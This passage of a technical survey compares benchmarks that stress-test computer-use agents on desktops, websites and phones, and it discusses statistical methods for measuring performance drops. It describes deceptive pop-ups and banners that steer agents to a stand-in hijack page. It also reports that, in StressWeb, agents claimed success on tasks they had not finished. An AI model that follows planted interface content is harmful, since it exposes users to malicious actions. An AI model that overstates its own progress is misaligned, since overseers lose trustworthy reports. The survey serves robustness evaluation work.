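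The same runs can also test the effect of the step limit. The software can copy the machine after step 10, run the success check on the copy, and let the agent continue to step 15. Repeating the experiment on the browser tasks that OSWorld-Noisy leaves out would show whether the results depend on the task set. The analysis can follow Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, who run each OSWorld task repeatedly and use paired statistical tests to compare each task with itself across conditions.

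Testers also need to confirm that each disturbance worked. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing agents while their environment changes, checks before any agent runs that each change happens at the right moment, happens only once and affects nothing else. It also checks that a scripted solution still passes. During the run, it records what the application displayed separately from what reached the model, since an agent can't respond to a screen it never received. It checks whether a run was valid before scoring it. A valid run in which the agent runs out of steps still counts as a failure.

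### Live tests of newer models

AgentHijack's results for general-purpose models are a poor guide to current models. Without any disturbance, GPT-4o scored 5.4%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 4.2% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 8.1%, so a disturbance could not lower their scores by much. Leading agents now score more than ten times as high.

*Benchmarking and Improving GUI Agents in High-Dynamic Environments* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents DynamicGUIBench, the closest live test with somewhat newer models. It builds on OSWorld and has 149 desktop tasks in which something important happens between two screenshots. In one example, an instruction to click "Refresh" appears after a cache error and then disappears, and an agent that missed it kept clicking "Login". The table compares each model's results with its scores on the ordinary OSWorld tasks, all with a limit of 50 steps.

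| Model | DynamicGUIBench | OSWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 15.1% | 25.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 10.7% | 19.8% |
| o3 | 8.7% | 17.2% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 8.1% | 27.2% |

The two benchmarks contain different tasks, so the differences between their scores don't measure the effect of the disturbances. The disappearing messages are also part of the task rather than stressors, because they carry information the agent needs. Taking more steps doesn't bring back a missed message, and raising the limit from 15 steps to 50 improved scores only slightly, from 14.8% to 15.1% for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 6.7% to 8.7% for o3.

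Kadu and colleagues tested much stronger models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, in simulated office applications. In one set of tasks, the agent books a clinic appointment, and the software changes the location of a session without notice after the portal has shown it. Opus 5 booked correctly in 0 of 16 tasks. It succeeded in 2 of 16 when the confirmation page reminded it to check the record and included a link to the record, and in 15 of 16 when the page also showed the current location.

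In another set of tasks, the agent approves an insurance claim, and the policy's limit changes while the agent is working. The correct payment is the claim minus the deductible (the part the customer pays), capped at the current limit. For a $900 claim with a $100 deductible, the correct payment is $800 under a $1,000 limit, but $700 if the limit falls to $700. Opus 5 checked the policy again without a reminder and was right in all ten tasks. Sonnet 5 was right in one of ten, or nine of ten when the approval page showed the current policy.

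These changes alter the correct answer, so the results do not measure robustness to clutter. They show that a strong recent model can still act on outdated information about the machine's state, and that the same model may recheck that state in one application but not in another.

Wu and colleagues used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 in RealGUINoise, but its tasks run on websites and phones. None of these tests provides scores for a current leading model on the same ordinary desktop tasks with and without disturbances. AgentHijack's code and settings are public, so a tester could get these scores by running a newer model on it. The tester would first need to fix the step limit, supply the password and replace the pop-up's instruction with a neutral message.

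## Disturbing tasks on websites and phones

Live tests on websites and phones include newer models than the desktop tests do. Wu and colleagues published RealGUINoise in September 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models than the ones it tested, but its results reflect current agents much better than those from AgentHijack or OSWorld-Noisy do.

### How RealGUINoise runs a task

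The benchmark has 172 web tasks and 35 phone tasks. Wu and colleagues saved working copies of real websites, including Google, the BBC, Amazon and YouTube, and added the disturbances to the copies' code. For phones, they changed the source code of five open-source Android apps, including a weather app and a shopping app. They report 42 disturbances, but their lists contain 39 for the web and seven for phones.

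The tests covered seven agent frameworks, five for the web and two for phones. A framework is the software that gives a model its observations and carries out its actions. Six used GPT-5.5. The seventh, Claude Computer Use, depends on Anthropic's own tools and used Claude Opus 4.8.

Each framework attempted each task three times in each condition, clean and stressed, with at most ten steps per run. The score is pass@3. A step is one cycle of the framework's own loop, which may contain several clicks or keystrokes, so ten steps allow more work in some frameworks than in others.

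GPT-5.5 also judged the runs, using a written standard for each task. Many buttons on a saved copy of a website don't work, so the judge had to pass any run in which the agent took the correct final action, even if an error page followed or the agent later became confused. This rule is lenient, because an agent that orders the right item and then a wrong one can still pass. The judge agreed with people on 94.4% of decisions about task success and 97.2% of decisions about safety. These percentages would fit a sample of 36 runs, with two disagreements about success and one about safety.

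### Task results

Every framework solved fewer tasks in the stressed condition. The relative drop in pass@3 ranged from 13.8% for OpenManus, a web framework, to 78.6% for AppAgent, a phone framework.

Self-Operating Computer was the strongest framework in both conditions, although it fell from 85.6% to 71.4%. WebVoyager fell from 31.3% to 17.9%. The absolute drops are almost equal, at 14.2 and 13.4 points, but WebVoyager's relative drop is much larger, at 42.9% compared with 16.6%.

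The two phone frameworks, Mobile-Agent-E and AppAgent, each solved 14 of the 35 clean tasks (40.0%). With disturbances, Mobile-Agent-E solved nine and AppAgent solved three. Both used GPT-5.5, so the difference comes from the frameworks or from chance, which is a real possibility with so few tasks.

Wu and colleagues also looked for features that make a framework robust. The table shows how each framework chooses where to click and how much its performance fell under visual disturbances.

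| Framework | What it receives | How it chooses a target | Relative drop, visual disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenManus | Text from its tools | Through its tools | 6.2% |
| Claude Computer Use | Screenshot | Screen coordinates | 6.6% |
| Self-Operating Computer | Screenshot | Screen coordinates | 10.1% |
| Mobile-Agent-E | Screenshot with recognised text and icons | Screen coordinates | 12.5% |
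| WebVoyager | Screenshot with marked elements, and their text | From the marked elements | 20.0% |
| Browser-Use | Screenshot and DOM | From a list of elements | 41.4% |
| AppAgent | Screenshot with labelled elements, and their text | From the labelled elements | 62.5% |

The frameworks that give coordinates lost 7 to 13%, while those that pick from a list of elements lost 20 to 63%. The list-based frameworks may have lost more because the disturbances are part of the page's code, so they also clutter the list.

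Wu and colleagues rightly treat these comparisons as exploratory, because the frameworks also differ in their instructions, memory, planning and platform, and one uses a different model. The phone figures are especially weak evidence because they could reflect just eight clean successes per framework, of which Mobile-Agent-E lost one and AppAgent lost five. A better test would keep the framework and model fixed and change only how the agent selects targets.

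### Why timing and meaning did more harm than looks

The relative drop was 35.3% for temporal disturbances, 26.7% for logical ones, 23.1% for behavioural ones and 16.0% for visual ones. Wu and colleagues suggest that an agent can read the current screen correctly and still be wrong about its progress. If an agent presses "Search" on a slow page and the next screenshot still shows the old page, the agent may conclude that its click missed and press again, or look for another search box.

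The ten-step limit probably adds to the effect. If a task takes six steps, an agent has four to spare, and a slow page or an unwanted redirect can use those up quickly. A new font takes no extra steps unless the agent misreads it.

The averages also depend on which disturbances are in each category. Blurring the page and removing its colour barely reduced success, but embedding one web page inside another, also a visual disturbance, reduced it to zero. Incoming calls and notification banners on phones also reduced success to zero. Both are temporal disturbances, so they raise that category's average loss. If the 35 phone tasks are spread evenly over the seven phone disturbances, each of these two phone results is based on only five tasks.

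The order of the categories may therefore not hold for other disturbances. It is reasonable evidence that a test limited to fonts, colours and themes would miss much of the loss, but it does not show that every slow page is worse than every visual change.

### What counted as unsafe

The researchers listed unsafe actions and consequences for individual tasks. One listed consequence was reaching the "You are hijacked!" page, which stands in for real harm such as a malicious download. A run counted as unsafe if the agent took a listed action or caused a listed consequence at any point, even if it later completed the task. If a task had no list, the judge decided whether the agent had stayed within the task and avoided generally risky behaviour.

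Claude Computer Use had the largest drop in safety among the web frameworks, from 98.6% of runs being safe to 78.6%. The other web frameworks had smaller relative drops, the smallest being 3.2%. On phones, both frameworks were safe in every clean run, but the share of safe runs fell to 80.0% for Mobile-Agent-E and 54.3% for AppAgent.

In one failure, the agent had to look up a calorie count on Google. A pop-up with a search box appeared, and the agent typed its query there instead of on the real page. Its next click led to the hijack page. It used the browser's back button to return but finished without an answer. In another failure, the agent had to find a white dress in a shop and clicked on a deceptive banner. When the hijack page appeared, the agent searched the page's source code for "white dress" and then "dress". It finally returned to the shop's search box but ran out of steps before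 reporting a result.

Clean pages have no fake search boxes or deceptive banners, so agents have few opportunities to do anything unsafe there, and near-perfect scores on clean pages are expected. The drop from those scores mostly reflects how often the agents touched planted content, and is weaker evidence of how ordinary clutter affects them. The score also gives the same weight to one quickly undone click on a banner as to a series of harmful actions.

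Another problem with the judge's instructions is the rule that if the listed consequence appears, the agent must have done something unsafe. If a disturbance opened the hijack page without any action by the agent, the judge would unfairly blame the agent. Testers who reuse this measure should record which action led to the page and run each disturbed task once with an agent that does nothing.

Wu and colleagues also measure how far an agent's route departs from its route in the clean condition, which can reveal detours even in successful runs.

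### StressWeb: when a click stops working

RealGUINoise mixes mild and severe changes within each category. *StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) uses only six disturbances and applies each one to every task. The benchmark's 149 tasks run on ten websites built for the test, including a shop, a calendar, an email service and a file manager. An automated system wrote the sites to support the tasks, and people then checked and corrected them.

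The eight models received screenshots, the DOM and a history of their actions, and could take up to 100 steps. A script checked whether they passed milestones, such as reaching the right page or completing a form. The score is the share of milestones passed, so an agent can earn credit for a task it doesn't finish. The table shows the averages for the eight models.

| Condition | What changes | Milestones passed | Absolute drop | Relative drop |
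|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | – | 53.9% | – | – |
| DOM noise | Split text, hidden decoy elements, altered attributes | 49.9% | 4.0 points | 7% |
| Action failure | 35% chance that a click or text entry has no effect | 46.2% | 7.7 points | 14% |
| Altered rendering | Elements resized, rotated or shifted | 45.8% | 8.1 points | 15% |
| Pop-ups | Windows that the agent must deal with first | 43.0% | 10.9 points | 20% |
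| Double click, with notice | Some buttons need a double click, and the page states this | 31.3% | 22.6 points | 42% |
| Double click, no notice | The same, but a single click only selects the item | 26.2% | 27.7 points | 51% |

The double-click rule did by far the most harm. It also trapped agents in loops. In about 96% of runs under this rule, the agent took the same action at least twice in a row, compared with 58.4% of clean runs. The longest streak was 92 identical actions.

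A written notice of the rule raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 28.9% to only 39.0%, and GLM-4.6V's score barely rose, from 20.5% to 20.8%. GLM-4.6V may have overlooked the notice or failed to act on it.

People passed every milestone in every condition. They took an average of 7.0 steps on the clean sites and 7.7 when they had to discover the double-click rule. When 35% of actions failed, they took 10.3 steps. This is close to the 10.8 attempts that seven successful actions would take on average, so people seem to have simply retried the failed actions. The disturbances are therefore fair in that people can easily overcome them.

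Double clicks are normal in a file manager but rare on ordinary buttons and links. The result is strong evidence that these models struggled to revise a familiar rule, but it doesn't show how much performance would drop on a typical website, where such rules seldom change. The 20% drop with pop-ups is more relevant to everyday use.

Agents also reported success on tasks they had not completed. Bai and colleagues found this on the clean sites too, but it was much worse when the effects of clicks changed, with up to 5.3 claimed successes for every real one. Anyone relying on the agent's own reports would hardly notice the loss in performance.

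The benchmark provides limited evidence about current agents because all eight models date from 2025 and were weak on these sites even without disturbances. In that undisturbed setting, they averaged about 62 steps on tasks that people finished in seven. o4-mini had both the highest score without disturbances, 61.4%, and the highest average across the six disturbances, 48.2%.

### Three tests on phones

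Phone agents face some additional disturbances, such as an incoming call that can fill the whole screen, an app's request for the user's location, or a layout change when the phone is turned. Three benchmarks test such conditions in running Android apps. D-GARA (Chen and colleagues, November 2025) interrupts tasks in popular commercial apps. The other two, both from August 2026, build on AndroidWorld, a standard set of 116 tasks on a simulated Android phone. *AndroidReality* (Liu, Da and colleagues) applies one disturbance to each task. *Are Android GUI Agents Robust Against Runtime Anomalies?* (Gan, Zhao and colleagues) presents AnTrap, which also imitates the agent's own mistakes.

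| | D-GARA | AndroidReality | AnTrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 152 in eight apps | 116 | 236 |
| Disturbances | Five categories | 24 types, one per task | Ten types, each tested across the task set |
| Models | Five, from 2024 and 2025 | Eight open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters | 16, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4 |
| Measure | Success rate | Success rate | Pass@3 |
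| Model with the best clean score | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80.3% to 68.4% | GUI-Owl-1.5-32B, 67.7% to 43.1% | Claude Sonnet 4.6, 74.2% to 66.5% |
| Worst condition | Dialogs that offer only the harder choice | Message notification | Sudden jump to the home screen or another app |

The drops in the table are not a ranking of the models, since the tasks, disturbances and measures all differ.

### A permission dialog, step by step

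Suppose a user asks an agent for a driving route in Amap, a Chinese map app. When D-GARA detects at least three of the labels "Drive", "Nearby", "Metro" and "Mine" on the screen, it displays a dialog requesting access to the phone's location. The agent can choose "Accept" or "Deny", and neither choice leads straight back to the route.

If the agent dismisses the dialog by choosing "Deny", the software closes Amap. The agent then has to notice that it is no longer in the app, reopen it and repeat any lost work.

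If the agent chooses "Accept", the phone's settings open. The agent then has to turn on the permission, return to Amap and continue from where it stopped.

**Being diverted.** After either choice, the agent may lose track of the original task. It might browse other settings until it runs out of steps, or treat closing the dialog as the end of the task. Something similar happened in AndroidReality when a security pop-up appeared during GUI-Owl-32B's task of recording an audio clip. The agent opened the security settings and never returned to the recorder, although it had completed the same task without the pop-up.

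This dialog is harder than the usual Android one, which grants the permission without sending the agent to the settings. The detour tests whether the agent can resume its task afterward, which a pop-up with a "Close" button does not test.

D-GARA's success check tests only for the required screen, so an agent can grant access and still pass, as it can with the permission requests in OSWorld-Noisy. A tester should therefore state in the instruction which permissions the agent may grant.

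### D-GARA's results

Chen and colleagues built a separate app that shows the dialogs, with text from a settings file, so the dialogs look the same on every phone. About 43% of the interruptions concern the network, such as a lost Wi-Fi connection, and 28% concern the battery or an overheating phone. Update prompts and feedback forms together make up 11%, and permission requests and app crashes make up 9% each.

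The published percentages are precise enough to recover how many of the 152 tasks each model solved, and how many changed in each direction:

| Model | Solved, clean | Solved, interrupted | Lost | Gained | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 122 | 104 | 32 | 14 | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 105 | 92 | 35 | 22 | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 105 | 70 | 49 | 14 | 33% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-72B | 77 | 60 | 40 | 23 | 22% |
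| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 91 | 41 | 55 | 5 | 55% |

With interruptions, GPT-4o failed 35 tasks that it had solved without them, but solved 22 that it had failed. Interruptions such as battery warnings rarely make a task easier, so most of these gains probably reflect ordinary variation between runs, as must some of the losses. A difference this large would arise by chance about one time in nine, so it is uncertain whether the interruptions caused GPT-4o's drop. The effect on AgentCPM-GUI-8B is clear, with 55 losses and five gains.

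GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash did best when the interruption was a permission request. They still completed every task they had solved without one. Chen and colleagues suggest that common knowledge is enough to deal with these requests, but only about 14 tasks included them.

When a dialog offered a way to skip it, the agents usually took it, choosing "Close" over "Install Now" in an update prompt, for example. Chen and colleagues therefore ran another test with only the harder option. Qwen2.5-VL-7B completed 96.2% of the tasks it had solved in the clean condition when both buttons were present, but 41.3% with only the harder one. AgentCPM-GUI-8B fell from 82.4% to 9.3%. The percentages imply that the two tests used different numbers of tasks, so differences between the tasks may explain part of the gap. The gap is still large enough to suggest that a high score on pop-ups with a "Close" button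 is a poor measure of an agent's ability to recover from a detour.

A crash can also make an agent's history misleading. In one run, GPT-4o typed a search term before the app crashed, then correctly reopened the app and returned to the search page. Its history still contained the typing step, but the search box now showed a suggestion from the app. GPT-4o pressed "Search" without typing the term again and failed the task.

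In the main results, agents chose an action from the screenshot but took the coordinates from the app's list of elements. Without that list, Gemini 2.5 Flash's clean score fell from 80.3% to 45.3%, a much larger drop than the interruptions caused. Adding interruptions then lowered the score by only 4 more points, to 41.3%, perhaps because the agent had fewer successes left to lose.

### AndroidReality: layout changes and notifications

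AndroidReality sorts its 24 disturbances into three groups. Changes to the observation, such as a smaller display scale, a dark theme or landscape orientation, usually last the whole task. Interruptions, such as advertisements, notifications and update prompts, appear at a set step. Faults in carrying out the agent's actions include delays, taps that do nothing and apps that freeze.

Each task has one disturbance, which is the same for every model, and each model attempts the task once. The step limit is 20 times the number of steps a person needs.

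Liu and colleagues report drops of 13 to 36 points, but the largest are for UI-TARS models, whose clean scores come from an earlier paper. The six GUI-Owl models, which the team ran in both conditions, dropped by 13 to 25 points. Larger models did not have smaller drops. GUI-Owl-7B fell from 63.8% to 48.3%, while GUI-Owl-32B fell from 64.7% to 41.8%.

The message notification harmed these six models most, cutting their average success rate on the affected tasks from 73.3% to 13.3%. A smaller display scale cut it from 59.4% to 12.5%, and a frozen screen from 69.4% to 47.2%. These are the three worst of the disturbances that harmed all six models, but the notification scores suggest that it was tested on only five tasks. RealGUINoise also found notification banners very damaging, again on a handful of tasks. These two small results make notifications worth testing on more tasks, but they do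 not show that a 60-point drop is typical.

Liu and colleagues read through the failed runs and found four recurring problems:

- The agent taps where a button would be in the normal layout, misses, and repeats the same tap, sometimes dozens of times.
- A tap has no effect, but the agent carries on as if it had worked.
- The agent treats an interruption as part of the task.
- The agent closes the interruption correctly, then resumes at the wrong point or stops.

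The last problem is easy to overlook if a test checks only whether the pop-up has gone.

### AnTrap: outside interruptions and the agent's own errors

Gan and colleagues extended AndroidWorld to 236 tasks and tested them under ten kinds of trap. Some come from outside the agent, such as a pop-up, missing images, an unresponsive screen or a jump to another app. Others imitate the agent's own errors, for instance by moving a tap away from its target, turning it into a long press, or forcing the agent into a loop.

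To imitate a mistaken belief, the software shows the agent a false screen for one step, then deletes that screen from the agent's history but keeps the agent's response. For example, if the false screen shows a finished recording, the agent may note that the clip is saved. On the next turn, it sees the real screen, with no saved clip, alongside its own incorrect note. To recover, it has to rely on the screen rather than the note.

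These imitated errors are not stressors by definition, because they change what the agent believes or does rather than the interface. They are useful for testing recovery, but including them in an overall average combines two different abilities. The table lists some of the traps separately.

| Model | Clean | Pop-up or alert | Missing or hidden content | Jump to another app or home screen | Misplaced tap | Loop | Average, all traps |
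|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.2% | 64.8% | 66.1% | 63.1% | 69.9% | 61.9% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.9% | 61.9% | 68.6% | 61.4% | 68.6% | 62.3% | 63.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.3% | 55.1% | 53.8% | 52.5% | – | 51.7% | 56.6% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 63.1% | 43.2% | 57.6% | 26.3% | 59.3% | 35.6% | 47.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 29.7% | 28.0% | 27.1% | 13.6% | 17.8% | 20.8% | 21.8% |

The worst trap differed by model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worst on the loop, GPT-5.4 on an unresponsive screen (50.0%), and Gemini 3 Pro on a false or outdated screen (60.2%). Across all 16 models, a jump to the home screen or another app caused the largest average drop, about 12 points. Pop-ups and alerts lowered scores by about 11 points on average, and missing or hidden content by about 4.

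People solved 94.1% of the clean tasks and averaged 93.4% on the traps they attempted, so the traps rarely made a task impossible. The agents' scores are pass@3, so they can hide a loss of reliability. They also vary by chance. GUI-Owl-1.5-8B-Instruct, for example, solved 64.8% of the clean tasks but 66.9% with hidden content, so differences of 2 or 3 points between traps are too small to interpret.

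### Why the tests disagree about appearance

Changes in appearance did the least harm in RealGUINoise, and hidden content was among the milder traps in AnTrap. In AndroidReality, however, changes to the observation did the most harm overall, and faults in the agent's actions did the least. These results differ at least partly because of how severe the disturbances were.

A missing image in AnTrap may affect a single step, whereas a change of display scale in AndroidReality lasts for the whole task and can make every tap miss. AndroidReality's faulty taps are mild, because each tap has an 8% chance of doing nothing and about 43% of ten-step runs would contain no failed tap. Bai and colleagues used 35% in StressWeb, so fewer than 2% of ten-step runs would have no failures.

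The step limits also differ. An agent allowed 20 times as many steps as a human takes can repeat a failed tap and still have plenty left, and Liu and colleagues attribute the small effect of such faults to these retries. In RealGUINoise, which allows ten steps, each retry uses a tenth of the limit. A generous limit therefore makes faulty taps look less harmful, but it does little for changes in layout, because repeating a tap doesn't help if the button has moved.

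Third, the papers tested different models. AndroidReality used open models that read only the screenshot and may have learned where buttons usually appear. GPT-5.5 may adapt better, but even in RealGUINoise its results on phones depended heavily on the framework it ran in.

As with AgentHijack's resolution change, part of AndroidReality's loss could come from an error in how the test software converts coordinates. A tester can rule this out by sending a scripted tap to a known button after each change of scale or orientation.

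Two further checks would help settle the disagreement. Counting only the AndroidReality successes reached within a tight step limit would show how much its ranking depends on the long limit. The recorded runs may already contain the data for this. Running GPT-5.5 on the same display changes would show whether a stronger model still loses as much.

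## Measuring and reporting the loss in performance

After running the same tasks with and without a stressor, a tester has to reduce the results to a figure. The way the tester does this can change the apparent loss considerably. In this invented example, an agent attempts four tasks four times in each condition:

| Task | Clean successes | Stressed successes | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 points |
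| B | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 50 points |
| C | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 25 points |
| D | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | −25 points |
| All | 10 of 16 (62.5%) | 8 of 16 (50%) | 12.5 points |

A defensible procedure has five steps:

1. Run every task equally often in both conditions, with the same model, instructions, starting snapshot and step limit. Alternate the conditions, so that a slow server or an updated website affects both.
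2. Discard invalid runs by a rule fixed in advance, before looking at the scores.
3. For each task, subtract the stressed success rate from the clean one.
4. Average these differences to get the absolute drop, here 12.5 points. Divide it by the average clean success rate to get the relative drop, here 20%.
5. Estimate how much the result could vary by chance.

The relative drop should be calculated from the average scores, not by averaging the relative drops of individual tasks. Task D's relative drop is undefined because its clean score is zero.

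### Absolute and relative drops

An agent can look good on one of the two measures and bad on the other. The table averages each model's scores over the nine disturbances in AgentHijack, using Sun and colleagues' published results.

| Model | Clean | Stressed average | Absolute drop | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 24.21% | 18.13% | 6.08 points | 25% |
| UI-TARS-72B-DPO | 22.38% | 16.36% | 6.02 points | 27% |
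| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 10.99% | 7.08% | 3.91 points | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.11% | 5.56% | 2.55 points | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 5.38% | 3.51% | 1.87 points | 35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.23% | 2.26% | 1.97 points | 47% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet has one of the smallest absolute drops and the largest relative drop, but neither figure is good evidence of its robustness. Its percentages are consistent with solving 15 of 355 tasks in the clean condition and an average of eight with disturbances. Its absolute drop could not have exceeded its clean score of 4.23%, which is a floor effect. The relative drop is not limited in this way, but it is unstable because it depends on so few tasks. If the model had solved 12 tasks in the clean run instead of 15, the relative drop would have been 33%.

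When an agent's clean score is so low that it has little room to fall, the remedy is to include more tasks that the agent can usually do. This floor effect does not explain every small drop, though. In AndroidReality, GUI-Owl-1.5-4B lost only 2.27 points under interruptions such as pop-ups and notifications. Liu and colleagues attribute this to its low clean score of 43.1%, but that score leaves plenty of room for a larger drop.

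For strong agents, the relative drop can understate the loss. If an agent's success rate falls from 90% to 80%, the relative drop is only 11%, but the agent fails twice as often. The doubling matters more to an employer who has to correct every failed task. It is safest to report both scores and the number of tasks, so that readers can calculate any of these measures.

### An average that includes the clean run

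Sun and colleagues report an average of 18.74% for UI-TARS-1.5-7B and compare it with the clean score of 24.21%. However, that average includes the clean score as one of its ten values. The nine stressed scores alone average 18.13%.

Averaging the clean score with the nine stressed scores reduces the apparent drop from 6.08 points to 5.47. This kind of average always makes the drop exactly a tenth too small when there are nine stressors, and would make it a third too small if there were only two.

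A similar dilution affects an experiment by Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, who tested whether agents are sensitive to cosmetic changes in OSWorld. The baseline was three runs in the ordinary environment. The "perturbed" set reused the first of those runs and added one run in each of two altered environments. Claude Sonnet 4.6's average success rate fell 2.7 points, from 70.2% in the baseline to 67.5% in the perturbed set. If the shared run scored about the same as the other baseline runs, the two altered environments lowered the success rate by about 4 points on average.

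### How repeated attempts change the result

Suppose an agent's chance of completing a task falls from 0.8 to 0.5 under a stressor, and it makes three attempts. If *p* is the chance of success on one attempt, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)³, and the chance of three successes is *p*³.

| Measure | Clean | Stressed | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-run success | 0.800 | 0.500 | 37.5% |
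| At least one success in three (pass@3) | 0.992 | 0.875 | 12% |
| Success in all three | 0.512 | 0.125 | 76% |

The last measure is often written pass^3. Unlike pass@3, it exposes the loss of reliability.

Pass@k can rise when the success rate falls. In the example at the start of this section, pass@4 rises from 75% to 100% because the agent solves task D once under the stressor. The share of tasks it solves every time falls from 50% to 25%.

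These calculations assume that attempts are independent (the result of one doesn't affect the others), which is false if the agent remembers earlier attempts or the tester doesn't fully reset the machine. The calculations also apply only to a single task, or to a set of tasks that are equally hard for the agent, whereas tasks in real benchmarks vary widely in difficulty. In Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues' baseline, GPT-5, working in a framework called Agent S3, succeeded in 57.6% of its runs and solved 45.4% of the tasks in all three runs. If every task had had a 57.6% chance of success, the agent would have solved only 19% of them in all three runs. It must have solved some tasks almost every time and others almost never. Over ten attempts, it solved about 78% of the tasks at least once, but only about 36% every time.

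A reader therefore can't work out the success rate from a published pass@3. The tester has to publish how often each task succeeded. From *c* successes in *n* runs of a task, the usual estimates are

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With six successes in ten runs, 20 of the 120 possible groups of three runs contain only successes and four contain only failures. Pass^3 is therefore 0.167 and pass@3 is 0.967. The benchmark's score is the average over its tasks.

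*Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that pass@k is the wrong measure for GUI agents. The measure comes from code generation, where a programmer can test several candidate programs and keep one that works. A GUI agent changes the machine as it works, so a failed attempt may already have sent an email or deleted a file.

They also recorded a strong model's successful runs and had a small script repeat the same clicks and keystrokes without reading the screen. The script scored 71.1% on OSWorld, compared with 70.6% for the model itself. D'Oro and colleagues prove that, if a task always starts and responds the same way, the expected score of such a script equals the original agent's pass@k. A high pass@k in the clean condition shows that the agent can find a working sequence of actions, but it is weak evidence of how reliably the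 agent would do so again. Success on a single attempt should be the main measure. Pass@k and pass^k are useful additions if the report gives all three.

### Variation without a stressor

An agent will complete some tasks in one condition and fail them in the other even if the stressor has no effect. In *GUI-HARVEST*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) ran six models three times on 361 OSWorld tasks, restoring the machine from a clean snapshot each time. Depending on the model, 11.8 to 20.4% of the tasks scored zero in at least one run and above zero in another.

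An agent can get the same total score in two runs while solving different tasks. In *ComponentBench* (2026), GPT-5 mini attempted the same set of tasks twice and solved 146 (52.5%) each time, but the outcome changed on 48 of the 278 tasks (17.3%). It solved 24 tasks only in the first run and 24 only in the second.

If a tester had kept only the 146 tasks that the model solved the first time, the second run would have shown a 16% loss even without a stressor. Any figure for the share of previously solved tasks that an agent "retains" under disturbance has the same problem. Testers who want only tasks the agent can do should select them using one set of clean runs and measure the drop against a second set.

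Setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model always choose its most likely output, doesn't remove the variation between runs. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tried this with UI-TARS-1.5 and also used a method that keeps other requests on the same server from affecting the output. The model's average success rate rose from 25.3% to 29.0%, but it still solved only 20.5% of tasks in all three runs. A Qwen model became less reliable with the same settings.

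Unclear instructions also affect success rates. Epoch AI found that many OSWorld instructions are moderately ambiguous, so an agent may pass or fail depending on which reasonable reading it chooses. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote the instructions to state the success criteria more clearly, GPT-5's success rate rose from 57.6% to 68.1%. This change is larger than the effect of many stressors, so the instructions must be worded identically with and without the stressor.

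The best control is a second set of clean runs. If two clean sets differ by 2 points, a 2-point drop under a stressor is weak evidence of anything. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) estimates how many complete runs of a benchmark are needed to detect a given difference reliably. At the median variation in its experiments, a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, each agent needs about nine runs for a difference of 2 points and 36 for a difference of 1 point. The estimates match a standard formula:

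runs per condition ≈ 16 × (standard deviation / difference)²

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs. A tester should use the benchmark's own standard deviation, because results usually vary more on a small test than on a large one.

More runs do not make up for a narrow choice of tasks. D'Oro and colleagues point out that tasks in the same application share menus and layouts, so an agent tends to pass or fail them together. Confidence intervals that treat every run as independent are therefore too narrow, and on realistic benchmark structures they could miss the true value more than half the time.

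D'Oro and colleagues instead use a hierarchical bootstrap. For each application, software draws tasks at random, allowing repeats, and then draws runs within those tasks in the same way. It recalculates the score and repeats the process many times. The middle 95% of these scores gives the interval. To get an interval for a drop in performance, the software should keep each task's clean and stressed runs together when drawing tasks.

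The Wilson interval is recommended for a single task with few runs because it avoids false certainty when every run succeeds or every run fails. If an agent succeeds in all three runs, the simplest interval is 100% to 100%, while the 95% Wilson interval is 44% to 100%.

### McNemar's test

Because each task appears in both conditions, a tester can count the tasks the agent lost (completed only without the stressor) and the tasks it gained (completed only with the stressor). McNemar's test compares these two counts and ignores tasks with the same outcome in both conditions. If the stressor had no effect, each changed task would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain.

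On RealGUINoise's 35 phone tasks, the number solved fell from 14 to 9 for Mobile-Agent-E and from 14 to 3 for AppAgent.

Suppose Mobile-Agent-E lost five tasks and gained none. If losses and gains were equally likely, the chance of all five being losses would be 1/32. Five gains would be just as unlikely, so a two-sided test doubles this to *p* = 0.0625, slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05. If AppAgent lost 11 tasks and gained none, the same calculation gives 2/2,048, or about 0.001.

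The totals do not reveal the actual losses and gains. Mobile-Agent-E could have lost seven tasks and gained two, for example, which gives *p* = 0.18. But the totals do set limits:

| Framework | Possible gains | Corresponding losses | Range of *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile-Agent-E | 0 to 9 | 5 to 14 | 0.06 to 0.40 |
| AppAgent | 0 to 3 | 11 to 14 | 0.001 to 0.013 |

Whatever the split, Mobile-Agent-E's drop doesn't reach the threshold and AppAgent's does. This doesn't establish that AppAgent is less robust, because comparing the two frameworks requires a separate test. With disturbances, they solved nine and three tasks, which could give a *p* anywhere from 0.03 to 0.15, depending on which tasks each one solved. The phone tasks also cover only five apps, so they are not fully independent, and the evidence is somewhat weaker than all of these *p*-values suggest.

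With more changed tasks, a tester can use an approximation. If *b* is the number of losses and *c* the number of gains, the test statistic is

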